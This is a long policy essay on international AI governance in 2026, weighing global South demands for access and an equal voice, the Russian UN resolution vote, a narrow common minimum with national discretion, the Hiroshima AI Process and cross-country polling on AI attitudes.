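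Defence is a better answer to cyberattacks. Executive Order 14409 tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and sets up a clearing house for finding and fixing software flaws. A well-defended hospital is safer from attackers everywhere, including those in countries that would never sign a treaty or would cheat on one. But potential victims pay for much of this defence, and some can't afford it. The US does accept some responsibility for harm abroad. Helberg said the US had managed the release of its most advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners" would not come under attack, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). But Washington decides who counts as a friend and how much care is enough.

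Governments can also settle cross-border problems through bilateral agreements to warn each other of incidents, share evidence or pay compensation. The US and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September. The most capable models come mainly from those two countries, so covering the world would not require a deal between every pair of governments. If each of the UN's other 191 members made one deal with Washington and one with Beijing, 383 agreements would be enough, including the one between the US and China. The terms would depend on what each country had to offer. China can threaten American interests and offer restraint in return, but Fiji has no frontier developers to restrain and would probably have to accept whatever terms it was given.

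## The case for putting access and an equal voice first

Most UN members are in Fiji's position, and many of their governments argue that a framework drafted without them would be unfair. They can also argue that it wouldn't last, because a country that neither shaped a rule nor gained from it has little reason to enforce it.

Several leaders made this case at the UN in September 2026, in speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called AI "a technology that will affect every State" and said every state should have had the opportunity to shape its rules. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have "a stake in shaping the rules". Prime ministers Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh and Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of the Congo warned that the digital divide could turn into an AI divide. Rahman asked for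 technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Suminwa Tuluka backed a proposed capacity-building fund to help countries gain the computing power, skills and institutions to use and oversee AI.

Their case combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Going without AI is itself a risk.
- Rules that a few countries write for everyone lack legitimacy.
- Safety rules can protect whoever is already ahead.

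A government can believe all of this and still worry about frontier AI. South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian call three days before Lamola spoke. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took seriously the calls to slow frontier development.

### The risk of going without

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, who delivered the line about "paranoia", accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but added that they could also use it to transform healthcare, education and agriculture. If he is right, delaying AI also harms people, and a risk assessment that covers only the harm AI causes will leave them out.

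Suppose two countries are considering the same AI tool for finding tuberculosis in chest scans. One has few radiologists and the other has many. These invented figures show yearly deaths if clinics in each country scan 100,000 people.

| | Few radiologists | Many radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from missed cases without the tool | 100 | 20 |
| Deaths from missed cases with the tool | 60 | 15 |
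| Deaths from the tool's own errors | 10 | 10 |
| Effect of allowing the tool | 30 fewer deaths | 5 more deaths |

A regulator who looked only at the tool's own errors would see 10 deaths in each country and might ban it in both. The ban would save five lives a year in the country with many radiologists and lead to 30 more deaths a year in the other.

This is a good argument against applying one country's limits on ordinary AI products everywhere, but a much weaker one against testing whether frontier models could help someone make bioweapons. A three-month delay would lead to seven or eight deaths in the country with few radiologists, and only if the tool depended on the model being tested. Those deaths matter, but they are far fewer than a pandemic could cause.

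Permission to use AI also does little for people who can't get it. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and Brookings reports that a new commission of national leaders and technology executives has made reaching them its priority. The UN's scientific panel attributes the AI divide both to unequal access and to countries' unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. By the panel's figures, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for the other 191 UN members. Cheap chatbot subscriptions in Dhaka would improve access but wouldn't give Bangladesh more computing power or more influence over how AI develops, which helps explain why governments ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultations.

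### Rules made by a few

The best-known evidence on which countries write the rules for AI is *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles, the drafting of the Council of Europe's treaty, and declarations from the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of them, and that seven had taken part in all. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, repeats the figure of 118 but wrongly says that only seven of the UN's 193 members had participated, when 75 had joined at least one initiative.

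The fact that seven countries joined every initiative is less informative than it seems, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and no country outside the G7 could have joined them all. The 118 countries that joined none matter more, though the count leaves out the UN, where all of them have a seat.

They have also had more chances to speak since 2024. At July's Global Dialogue in Geneva, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that AI was too consequential for a few to shape (Zhang, 2026, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*). At a later discussion that Brookings summarised, more than one participant saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

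The practical argument for giving more countries a say is that they would be more likely to keep to what they sign. Wider participation can make a rule more legitimate without making it better, and seven countries could write a better testing standard than 193.

Suppose a safety agreement spares a country 10 units of harm a year and costs it 2 units to carry out, for a net gain of 8. If the country left, the other members' efforts would still spare it 9 units at no cost to itself, so it would be 1 unit better off outside. Members could keep it in by offering members-only access to computing power or training worth more than 1 unit. A say in the drafting could also help, because the country might find a cheaper way to meet the same duty.

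This argument is strongest for rules that many countries must carry out, such as those on reporting incidents or tracing fraud. For a rule that restricts only frontier developers, the consent of the United States and China matters far more than Fiji's. A country with no large data centres would barely weaken such a rule by leaving, however unfairly the rule had been drafted.

Some countries without frontier AI have something to bargain with. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, and Lamola wanted more of Africa's minerals processed on the continent. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but manufacturers use it mainly in batteries, so an export ban would probably hurt makers of cars and phones more than AI companies. It would also cost DR Congo a large part of its export income.

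### When pacing becomes gatekeeping

Dar told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." The White House's Kratsios had also warned that safety rules could protect established companies. Dar went further, because he worried about a few countries controlling access as well as a few companies. The United States is the most obvious of those countries.

Whether slowing down protects the leaders depends on where the limit falls. Suppose the leading developers' models score 100 on a capability scale, while a Pakistani developer's score 40 and improve by 15 points a year. If an agreement stops everyone at 100, the newcomer catches up in four years and the leaders lose their advantage. If the agreement instead requires an expensive licence for any new model above 50 and exempts existing models, a newcomer that can't afford the licence gets stuck at 50 within a year,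 while the leaders keep their models at 100. This design resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's treatment of the five nuclear-armed states.

Pakistan could therefore support a pause on frontier AI and oppose a licensing system on the same principle. Supporters of testing could partly answer the objection by charging fees in proportion to revenue or funding public laboratories where small developers could test their models. The Finnish-Norwegian call asked for evaluations that every region could trust but didn't say who would pay for them.

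Gatekeeping can also happen after a model is on sale. A hospital in Lahore that rents an American model over the internet depends on decisions in Washington. Those decisions can change quickly, as the US government's restriction of two Anthropic models in June showed. Brookings reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking in Geneva, called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. A contract might promise such access, but a government could still override it with export controls.

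### What China offers

China's answer relies heavily on open models. In October 2026 it released the *Global Governance: Xiong'an Vision*. According to Mills, the document supports UN-centred regulation and wider open-source cooperation, so that developing countries have equitable access to frontier AI and a voice in the rules. A separate Chinese action plan offers these countries training and technical resources.

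Open weights meet Dar's concern better than rented access does. Once a hospital has a copy of a model and the chips to run it, no foreign company or government can switch it off, though the hospital would still depend on someone abroad for chips and the next version. Nobody can recall the copy either, which may be acceptable for a model that reads scans. But the demand for equal access conflicts directly with the case for common limits when a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

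China is also building an institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Brookings. The organization will probably be based in Shanghai. At the same conference, China's main economic planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

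The 29 have committed themselves mainly to founding the organization. Chinese officials present it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation, and Mills adds policy coordination and capacity-building to its purposes. A prospective member would also want to know how much computing power it could expect, who would pay, and whether China could outvote or overrule the other members. Without good answers, a country might only replace its dependence on the American government with dependence on the Chinese government.

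The organization also does not yet speak for the global South as a whole. It has 29 signatories, about as many as the Finnish-Norwegian call and fewer than the 35 countries behind June's American-led statement on AI opportunity. Each of the three groups includes less than a fifth of the UN's members.

### The November vote

A vote in late November tested the appeal of these ideas among a much larger group. Russia brought a draft resolution on AI governance to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions and includes every UN member. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release that EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises. Several Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions. The yes votes were 58% of those cast for or against but came from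 only 41% of UN members.

The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and it supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, adds that the text calls for technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower digital divide.

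Few of the reported objections were to helping poorer countries. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its concerns were mainly procedural. Ireland, for the EU, argued that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. The UK said the vote showed a lack of consensus. The US objected more to the content, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It was probably referring to open-source AI, since RAPSI reports that some governments had complained during the negotiations about the attention open-source AI received. Those governments had also accused Russia of starting a parallel negotiation and of quoting selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary.

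Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had removed the most contentious passages. He didn't accept that procedure was the real issue. In *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology and development assistance.

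Earlier votes make his explanation harder to believe, at least as it applies to most of the objectors. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions by consensus, one led by the United States and the other, on closing the gap in access, led by China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026 it approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2 over American objections, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Many of the countries that voted no in November had therefore already accepted a resolution on access and the UN's new institutions. They may have disliked this sponsor and this text more than the resolution's aims. The United States is the most likely exception, because its policy has changed most since 2024.

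The yes votes also need careful interpretation. Mexico voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia, which might have seemed a likely supporter, abstained because nobody had secured funding for developing countries to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

Paying for travel would be a cheap way to address part of Zambia's complaint. Sending two delegates to New York from each of the 118 countries that the advisory body identified would cost about $1.2 million, at $5,000 per delegate. By comparison, the US State Department expects to make single awards of $1 million to $50 million from its fund for securing technology supply chains. Delegations can't attend without plane tickets, but the tickets wouldn't provide the engineers and lawyers they need to challenge a draft. The full General Assembly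 is due to consider the resolution in December.

### Censorship and rivalry

Critics can point out that Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft says that governments must respect and protect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, but such a resolution isn't binding, so North Korea could support that clause without changing anything at home. The draft also leaves out military AI, which lets Russia avoid an awkward discussion while it is fighting a war.

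These critics worry most about the phrase "digital sovereignty." It could mean that a country keeps its medical records on its own servers, but it could also mean that a government decides which foreign news its citizens may read and which answers a chatbot may give them. If every government has an equal voice, those that censor have as much say over such phrases as those that don't.

An equal voice for governments is also different from an equal voice for people. A meeting of governments gives Nicaragua's government a say, but not the journalists it has driven into exile. When the General Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, the EU stressed the panel's scientific independence and the involvement of groups other than governments, according to the United Nations. The Russian draft proposed reviewing the first year's work in a format for governments, RAPSI reports.

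Rahman's request for affordable technology is no less reasonable because Russia supports something similar, whatever Russia's motives, and Russia and its four co-sponsors cast only five of the 79 votes. President Trump's boast about the American lead over China also suggests that rivalry isn't confined to one side. If the richer democracies don't answer the demand for access, Moscow and Beijing will find it easier to present themselves as its champions. The democracies could make a funded offer of their own, open to countries that voted either way in November.

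Good motives among most of the 79 wouldn't answer the charge about censorship, because a few governments could still use a vague phrase as cover. Negotiators could give every country an equal say over testing, training and funds while keeping rules about lawful speech out of the agreement. That would help, but money for "AI skills" can pay to train censors as well as nurses. Donors would need to see how recipients spent it, and some recipients would call that gatekeeping too.

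## The case for a common minimum with national discretion above it

Under a common minimum, countries agree firmly on very little and leave the rest to national discretion. Keeping rules about speech out of an agreement is one example of this strategy.

For harms such as an AI-assisted pandemic, a modest minimum that covers the least careful country could do more good than a strict rule that leaves it out, because that country may cause most of the danger. Suppose companies in ten countries could release a model that helps someone start a pandemic. The yearly chance of such a release is 0.1% in each of nine countries and 5% in the tenth, which has no rules. The chance of at least one release is then about 5.9% a year. If the nine careful countries eliminated their risk, it would fall only to 5%. If all ten accepted a loose limit that brought the tenth country down to 1%, it would fall to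 1.9%.

A short list also gives governments fewer reasons to refuse. If a government has a 5% chance of finding any one clause unacceptable, it has an 86% chance of accepting all of a three-clause treaty (0.95³) but only a 13% chance of accepting a forty-clause one (0.95⁴⁰). In practice, negotiators trade clauses against each other, so the gap would be smaller.

### Agreeing without sharing reasons

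Governments could accept the same duty for different reasons. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) argued that citizens with conflicting religions and philosophies could support the same political principles for generations, because different premises can lead to the same conclusion. In his main example, one person supports basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration, another because he follows Kant or Mill, and a third because the political values seem sufficient by themselves. In an overlapping consensus like this, each person supports the shared principles on their own moral grounds.

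Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. His typical example was a treaty between two states, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a treaty on his ideas. He also described Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who would have stopped tolerating each other as soon as one side became dominant. His test was whether each side would keep supporting the agreement if it became the more powerful one.

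If the United States pulled far ahead of China in AI, it would probably still want every developer to prevent its models from helping with biological weapons, since a pandemic would kill Americans whoever was ahead. It would have much less reason to keep a limit on its own best models. The duty on biological weapons therefore does better on Rawls's test, although much of the support for it would come from self-interest, and Rawls wanted moral reasons. He was also writing about citizens of a single democracy, who share more of a political tradition than the UN's members do.

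Rawls was mainly interested in people who disagree about particular cases but can agree on abstract principles. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) instead considered how people can agree on what to do even when they disagree about the principles. He called the result an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people can support a law that protects endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, want stable ecosystems or hope to find new medicines.

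Sunstein's best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people wanted it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its seven members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted it to set whatever sentences would deter crime, but nobody had the evidence to do that in detail. The commission gave up on a general theory and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had already been giving. The losing side also gives up less in an agreement of this kind. In Sunstein's words, "They lose a decision, but not the world." A government that lost an argument about the deadline for reporting AI accidents wouldn't have to renounce its views on liberty or state authority.

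People can agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein pointed out that people who agree murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. Diplomats do the same whenever they endorse "trustworthy AI" without saying which systems would not qualify.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy. They wanted to reconcile researchers who worry about AI's present harms with those who worry about much more advanced systems, so applying their argument to countries extends it. They recommended these agreements where a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. They also insisted on concrete terms, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. A promise to "ensure responsible AI development" would discourage people from arguing about principles without changing what anyone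 did.

Stix and Maas's other main worry was that such agreements can be brittle, because the parties haven't worked out where their agreement ends. Two governments might ban models that help make pathogens, then disagree about a model that designs vaccines and needs much of the same knowledge. Stix and Maas thought policies against AI-enabled disinformation would be a natural subject for agreement. That seems plausible for two groups of researchers, but much less so for governments that can't agree on what disinformation is.

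### The three-layer proposal

The ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva published a detailed design in July 2026. Its author, Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes three layers:

1. A binding core deals with frontier AI that escapes human control, or that people misuse to cause biological, cyber or military harm.
2. Voluntary technical cooperation covers shared testing methods, common formats for incident reports, and documentation of models.
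3. National discretion covers everything else, including content, data, industrial policy and the everyday use of AI.

The core would apply only to models that took roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations to train and that have abilities well beyond those of earlier models. The lower figure is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so most general-purpose models would not be covered. The UN's scientific panel would review the threshold regularly.

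Requiring both size and ability could leave a gap. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations to train today, and better methods later cut that to a tenth. An equally dangerous model would then fall below the threshold. Stauffacher acknowledges that fixed numbers become less reliable as methods improve, which is why he wants the reviews. A rule that covered dangerous models of any size would close the gap sooner, but evaluators would have to test many more models.

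Stauffacher's precedent is banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, when regulators agreed on extra capital and closer supervision for banks whose failure could endanger the global system, and left most other banking rules to each country. This is a good precedent for keeping the scope narrow but a weaker one for binding duties, because the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, cannot make law. Its standards bind banks only when national authorities adopt them.

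Military harm also looks out of place in the core. Almost every government rejects biological weapons, but many use AI in their own armed forces and disagree about which uses are wrong. Including military misuse could drive away the governments whose companies build frontier models.

Stauffacher doesn't expect wide support for the core unless poorer countries get access to AI in return. He wants regional pools of computing power, public money for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus, and help for poorer countries to adapt open models. He compares this to the promise of peaceful nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many people in the global South think richer countries failed to keep. He therefore wants the help to be funded and to come early. The bargain makes sense only if the open models are not dangerous enough to belong in the core, since nobody can recall their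 weights once they are released.

### Equivalence instead of identical rules

Countries that want the same result may not need the same rule. Equivalence means accepting another country's different rules because they achieve that result. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) looked for equivalence in 327 policy documents and press releases from the G20, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. They used a language model for the first round of coding, then checked quotations and developed themes by hand.

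All four organisations prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work and climate policy, but they chose different tools. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favoured supervised trials called regulatory sandboxes, while the African Union wanted data that better represented Africans. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, concludes from this that governments should check whether a partner's rules protect people as well as their own do, and stop demanding identical rules.

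The advice is sensible, but the documents are better evidence of shared goals than of shared results. Suppose banks in two countries use AI that wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women who apply for loans. One country runs sandbox trials and the rate falls to 4%, while the other collects more representative data and the rate falls to 11%. Their policy documents could look equivalent despite very different results. To establish equivalence, governments would have to agree on an outcome and measure it.

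They would also have to want the same outcome. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025), a research summary, reports that APEC and the G20 promote the flow of data across borders, while ASEAN and the African Union prioritize controlling their own data. Each policy may suit its supporters, but the goals differ. A framework could let each country choose between the policies, but it couldn't treat them as equivalent.

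### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 has already tried a voluntary version of this approach. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lets governments take "their own unique approaches" to implementing these actions. Callegari and Alaamer, in *Diverging paths to AI governance*, see the process as a way to connect national systems without replacing them.

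In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting scheme in which organisations answer the same questions about how they manage AI risks and the OECD publishes their answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The number of organisations with published reports was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

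The OECD launched a new version on 28 May. It is simpler, has separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or use AI, and takes account of AI agents. The OECD (2026) says more than 50 organisations have pledged to report under it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD invites them to update their reports every year. Google and Anthropic were not on the list the OECD published the day after the launch.

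Readers have to take most of the answers on trust. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't check whether the answers are true, and a listing does not certify that an organisation follows the code. If a company falsely claimed to have tested a model for biological risks, these checks wouldn't reveal it, though the OECD could delist the company if it later discovered the false claim.

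Governments have readily joined the Friends Group, made up of countries that support the process. It had about 49 members when it started in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, and 66 by March 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). An earlier membership list, in the ministry's *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, includes the United States, Argentina, India and Nigeria, but not China. It also includes Laos and Vietnam, both one-party states, although the code's guidance to organisations is not to undermine "democratic values". Agreeing to such an abstract phrase is easy because each government can decide what it means. The process has much of the broad membership that a common minimum would need, but lacks the firm duties.

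### Four matters worked through

A workable framework could combine Stauffacher's narrow core with the equivalence approach. A duty would be common if a failure in one country could seriously hurt people in others and governments agreed on what counted as a failure. A duty would be equivalent if governments wanted the same measurable result but preferred different methods. Other decisions would stay national. The table applies this framework to four matters, using invented limits.

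| Matter | Duty | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Common | With the model's help, no more than 10% of beginners complete harmless stand-in tasks |
| Incident reporting | Common deadline, equivalent methods | Other members get a usable warning within 72 hours |
| Labels on synthetic media | Equivalent | A free tool recognises at least 90% of AI-made clips after ordinary editing |
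| Political speech | National | Deciding whether content is harmful means judging its message |

The limit on biological help would be a minimum standard of safety, and any country could be stricter. If a model helped 20% of beginners complete the tasks, no member could allow its release. If it helped 8%, most members could allow it, while a country with a national limit of 7% could refuse. But that refusal would achieve little if another member let the developer publish the weights, so open models might need a stricter common limit than models that stay on a company's servers.

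Members would need a common test as well as a common limit. Otherwise one member could test with easy tasks and another with hard ones, and their percentages would not be comparable. Rawls argued similarly that agreement on principles of justice has no effect without agreed rules for assessing the evidence.

One country might fine companies that fail to report incidents, while another might rely on a voluntary hotline. Officials could test both systems by simulating an accident and timing the warning. If it took 40 hours through the first system and 60 through the second, both would meet the common minimum. A third country whose warning took ten days would fail, even if it imposed heavy fines.

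Countries can share warnings even if they disagree about how likely a disaster is. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that people who can't agree on probabilities can still tell each other how they would respond to danger. A government that thinks loss of control is very unlikely gives up little by promising to report it. Mengesha also points to two models, the common vocabulary nuclear authorities use to classify accidents and the international health rules that require countries to report certain threats within a set time.

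Members would need to choose their shared vocabulary carefully. Chin, Raho and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* that words such as "security" have no universally accepted definition. If members had to report every "security incident", one might report a stolen model and another a chatbot that insulted the country's president. A list of reportable events, such as deaths, unauthorised access to computer systems or the theft of model weights, would be safer.

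Several techniques can work for labelling synthetic media, so countries could treat different methods as equivalent if they achieve similar results. One country might require a hidden watermark and another a signed digital record. If a free tool recognised 94% of edited clips in the first country and 92% in the second, each could accept the other's method. A visible caption that users could crop out would probably not qualify.

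A government might score 99% by putting each user's name in the watermark, which would also make satirists easy to find and punish. Under the Hiroshima code, the mark should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not include information about the user. A firmer rule would forbid members from requiring the user's identity. Some governments would refuse that rule, so the labelling duty might have to apply only to those that accepted both the duty and the ban.

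Political speech does not meet the test for a common duty because governments disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose someone uses AI to make a video in which a candidate confesses to fraud. The labelling duty could help viewers learn that the video was synthetic, and if hackers spread it through a broadcaster's account, the break-in could trigger an incident report. Each country would decide whether the video was unlawful deception or protected satire. This discretion would keep the AI agreement from becoming another place where governments vote on what people may say. It would not make censorship lawful, because existing human rights treaties would still apply.

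### How low the minimum sinks

A rule that needs everyone's consent can be only as strict as the least willing party allows. Suppose five governments would accept safety tests costing up to $2 million, $5 million, $6 million, $8 million and $9 million per model. A minimum acceptable to all five can require at most $2 million of testing. If the least willing government stays out, the other four can agree on up to $5 million.

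A common minimum could start with a small coalition. Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British policy institute, told a panel in New Delhi that global consensus on governing AI was "not going to happen in this geopolitical environment", according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026). She preferred smaller groups that could agree on priority issues and later expand through multilateral bodies. The treaty that protects the ozone layer grew in roughly this way, from a few dozen signatories to every UN member.

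A small coalition can attract more members by offering benefits for joining. Suppose a company sells a model in five countries and has to pay $1 million for the same test in each. If all five belonged to a coalition whose members accepted each other's results, the company would pay once and save $4 million, so it would have a reason to lobby its own government to join. Developing countries might care more about computing power or training. A government that would otherwise accept only $2 million of testing might accept $5 million if membership brought benefits worth more than the extra $3 million.

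The government least willing to join may be the one that matters most. In the earlier example, nine careful countries could write an excellent agreement and still face a 5% risk from the tenth. A coalition on biological weapons would therefore need at least one of the two leading AI powers early on, and a credible way to bring in the other. Later members would also have to accept rules they hadn't written, which governments in the global South already object to. The founders could partly answer that objection by publishing the conditions of entry and giving new members a full vote on revisions.

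### Who decides what goes on the list

Choosing what goes into a common minimum is itself a judgement about values. Suppose one AI risk has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, an average of 100 deaths a year, and errors in AI medical advice also kill 100 people a year. Only the first risk would qualify for Stauffacher's core, because he limits it to potentially catastrophic harms that cross borders. There are good reasons for that limit, since no hospital or regulator could contain a pandemic on its own. But a country where thousands of people depend on AI for medical advice might reasonably think the limit puts rich countries' fears ahead of its own problems.

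Advocates of a minimum can reply that governments don't have to give a harm equal weight to list it. Suppose a harm goes on the list if every government rates it at least 5. Three governments that rate a pandemic at 6, 8 and 10 would agree to include it, but agreeing on a single weight would be much harder.

They can also start from existing practice, as the sentencing commission did. Nearly every state has joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so a duty to keep AI from helping people make them would extend a judgement that governments have already made. No such treaty covers loss of control, and the US government has complained about a focus on speculative risks. States may therefore be able to agree on a duty to warn others about loss of control before they agree on any common limit. Starting from existing practice has its own bias. Sunstein wrote that the commission's starting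 point might have included old prejudices, and existing treaties tend to reflect what powerful states cared about when they wrote them.

A procedure for adding items would let other countries correct that. It might require two thirds of all members to agree, including two thirds of developing countries. A government that wanted forged election videos on the list might still lose the vote, but it could ban them at home. A domestic ban wouldn't protect it from a pathogen released abroad.

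## Do countries differ in values, in risk tolerance or in interests?

The reasons governments disagree determine how much a common minimum can contain. A government that rejects mandatory safety tests before release may think the danger is remote. If so, alarming test results could change its mind. It may instead fear that the tests would bankrupt its only AI company, in which case other countries could offer to pay for them. Or it may believe that no state should decide who can publish software, and then neither evidence nor money would do much to change its position. Research can therefore narrow differences over the size of a risk, and bargaining can settle differences of interest, but differences in values need national discretion. Differences in risk appetite need it too, at least where a country bears the risk itself.

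Governments rarely say whether they disagree over values, risk tolerance or interests, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it suggests that countries differ less in general caution than their leaders' speeches imply, and more in what they stand to gain and whom they trust.

### What people in different countries tell pollsters

Pew and Gallup each published a 37-country survey on AI in September 2026, five days apart. Pew found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*), while Gallup found more optimism than concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of Gallup's 37 countries, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The two surveys can both be right, since someone can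 enjoy using a chatbot and still expect it to eliminate a colleague's job.

In both surveys, worry was more common in rich countries. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

Pew's more detailed 2025 survey, reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), drew on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus separate American samples of 5,023 and 3,605. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both, and how far they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The figures below are percentages of adults.

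| | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust own country to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 44 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 37 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 36 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 70 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 41 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 46 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 89 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 55 |
| *Median of 25 countries* | 34 | 42 | 16 | 55 |

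The 34-point gap between the United States and South Korea, which looks like a difference in national character, is smaller than the gap between age groups in Greece. There, 59% of people aged 50 and over are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. A negotiator who claimed to speak for Greek values on AI would have to specify which Greeks hold them.

National averages also move quickly. The share of Americans who are mainly concerned about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center. That 15-point rise is almost as large as the gap between the United States and the median country in 2025. In Australia, the share who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% to 64% in two years, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

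The regions most worried about AI may also have changed since 2021. That year, the World Risk Poll surveyed about 125,000 people in 121 countries. Worldwide, 39% expected AI to mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, and 28% expected it to mostly harm them. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* describes optimism in technology hubs and distrust in low-income regions, which is roughly the opposite of what Pew and Gallup found in 2026. Some of the reversal may come from differences in question wording. The release of ChatGPT between the surveys may also have contributed, because many people who had once pictured AI as robots could now picture it as a program that helps with homework.

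### Does public worry lead to strict law?

Among these countries, greater public concern about AI does not consistently go with stricter law. The United States is among the most worried but has no general federal AI law. South Korea is among the least worried and has had one since January 2026, though its maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. Germany and Italy are both under the EU's AI Act, although their levels of concern differ by 21 points.

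A few cases can't rule out a weaker link, and the influence could run the other way, with good regulation making people less worried. Pew's survey gives some support to this second idea. Across its 25 countries, the correlation between concern and trust in the country's own regulation is about −0.5, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. In 19 countries, individuals who were mainly excited about AI were also more likely than those mainly concerned to trust their country to regulate it.

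A worried Italian may therefore consider AI no more dangerous than a calm German does, but have less confidence that their own government will deal with it. A competent regulator could narrow such a gap in confidence without changing anyone's values.

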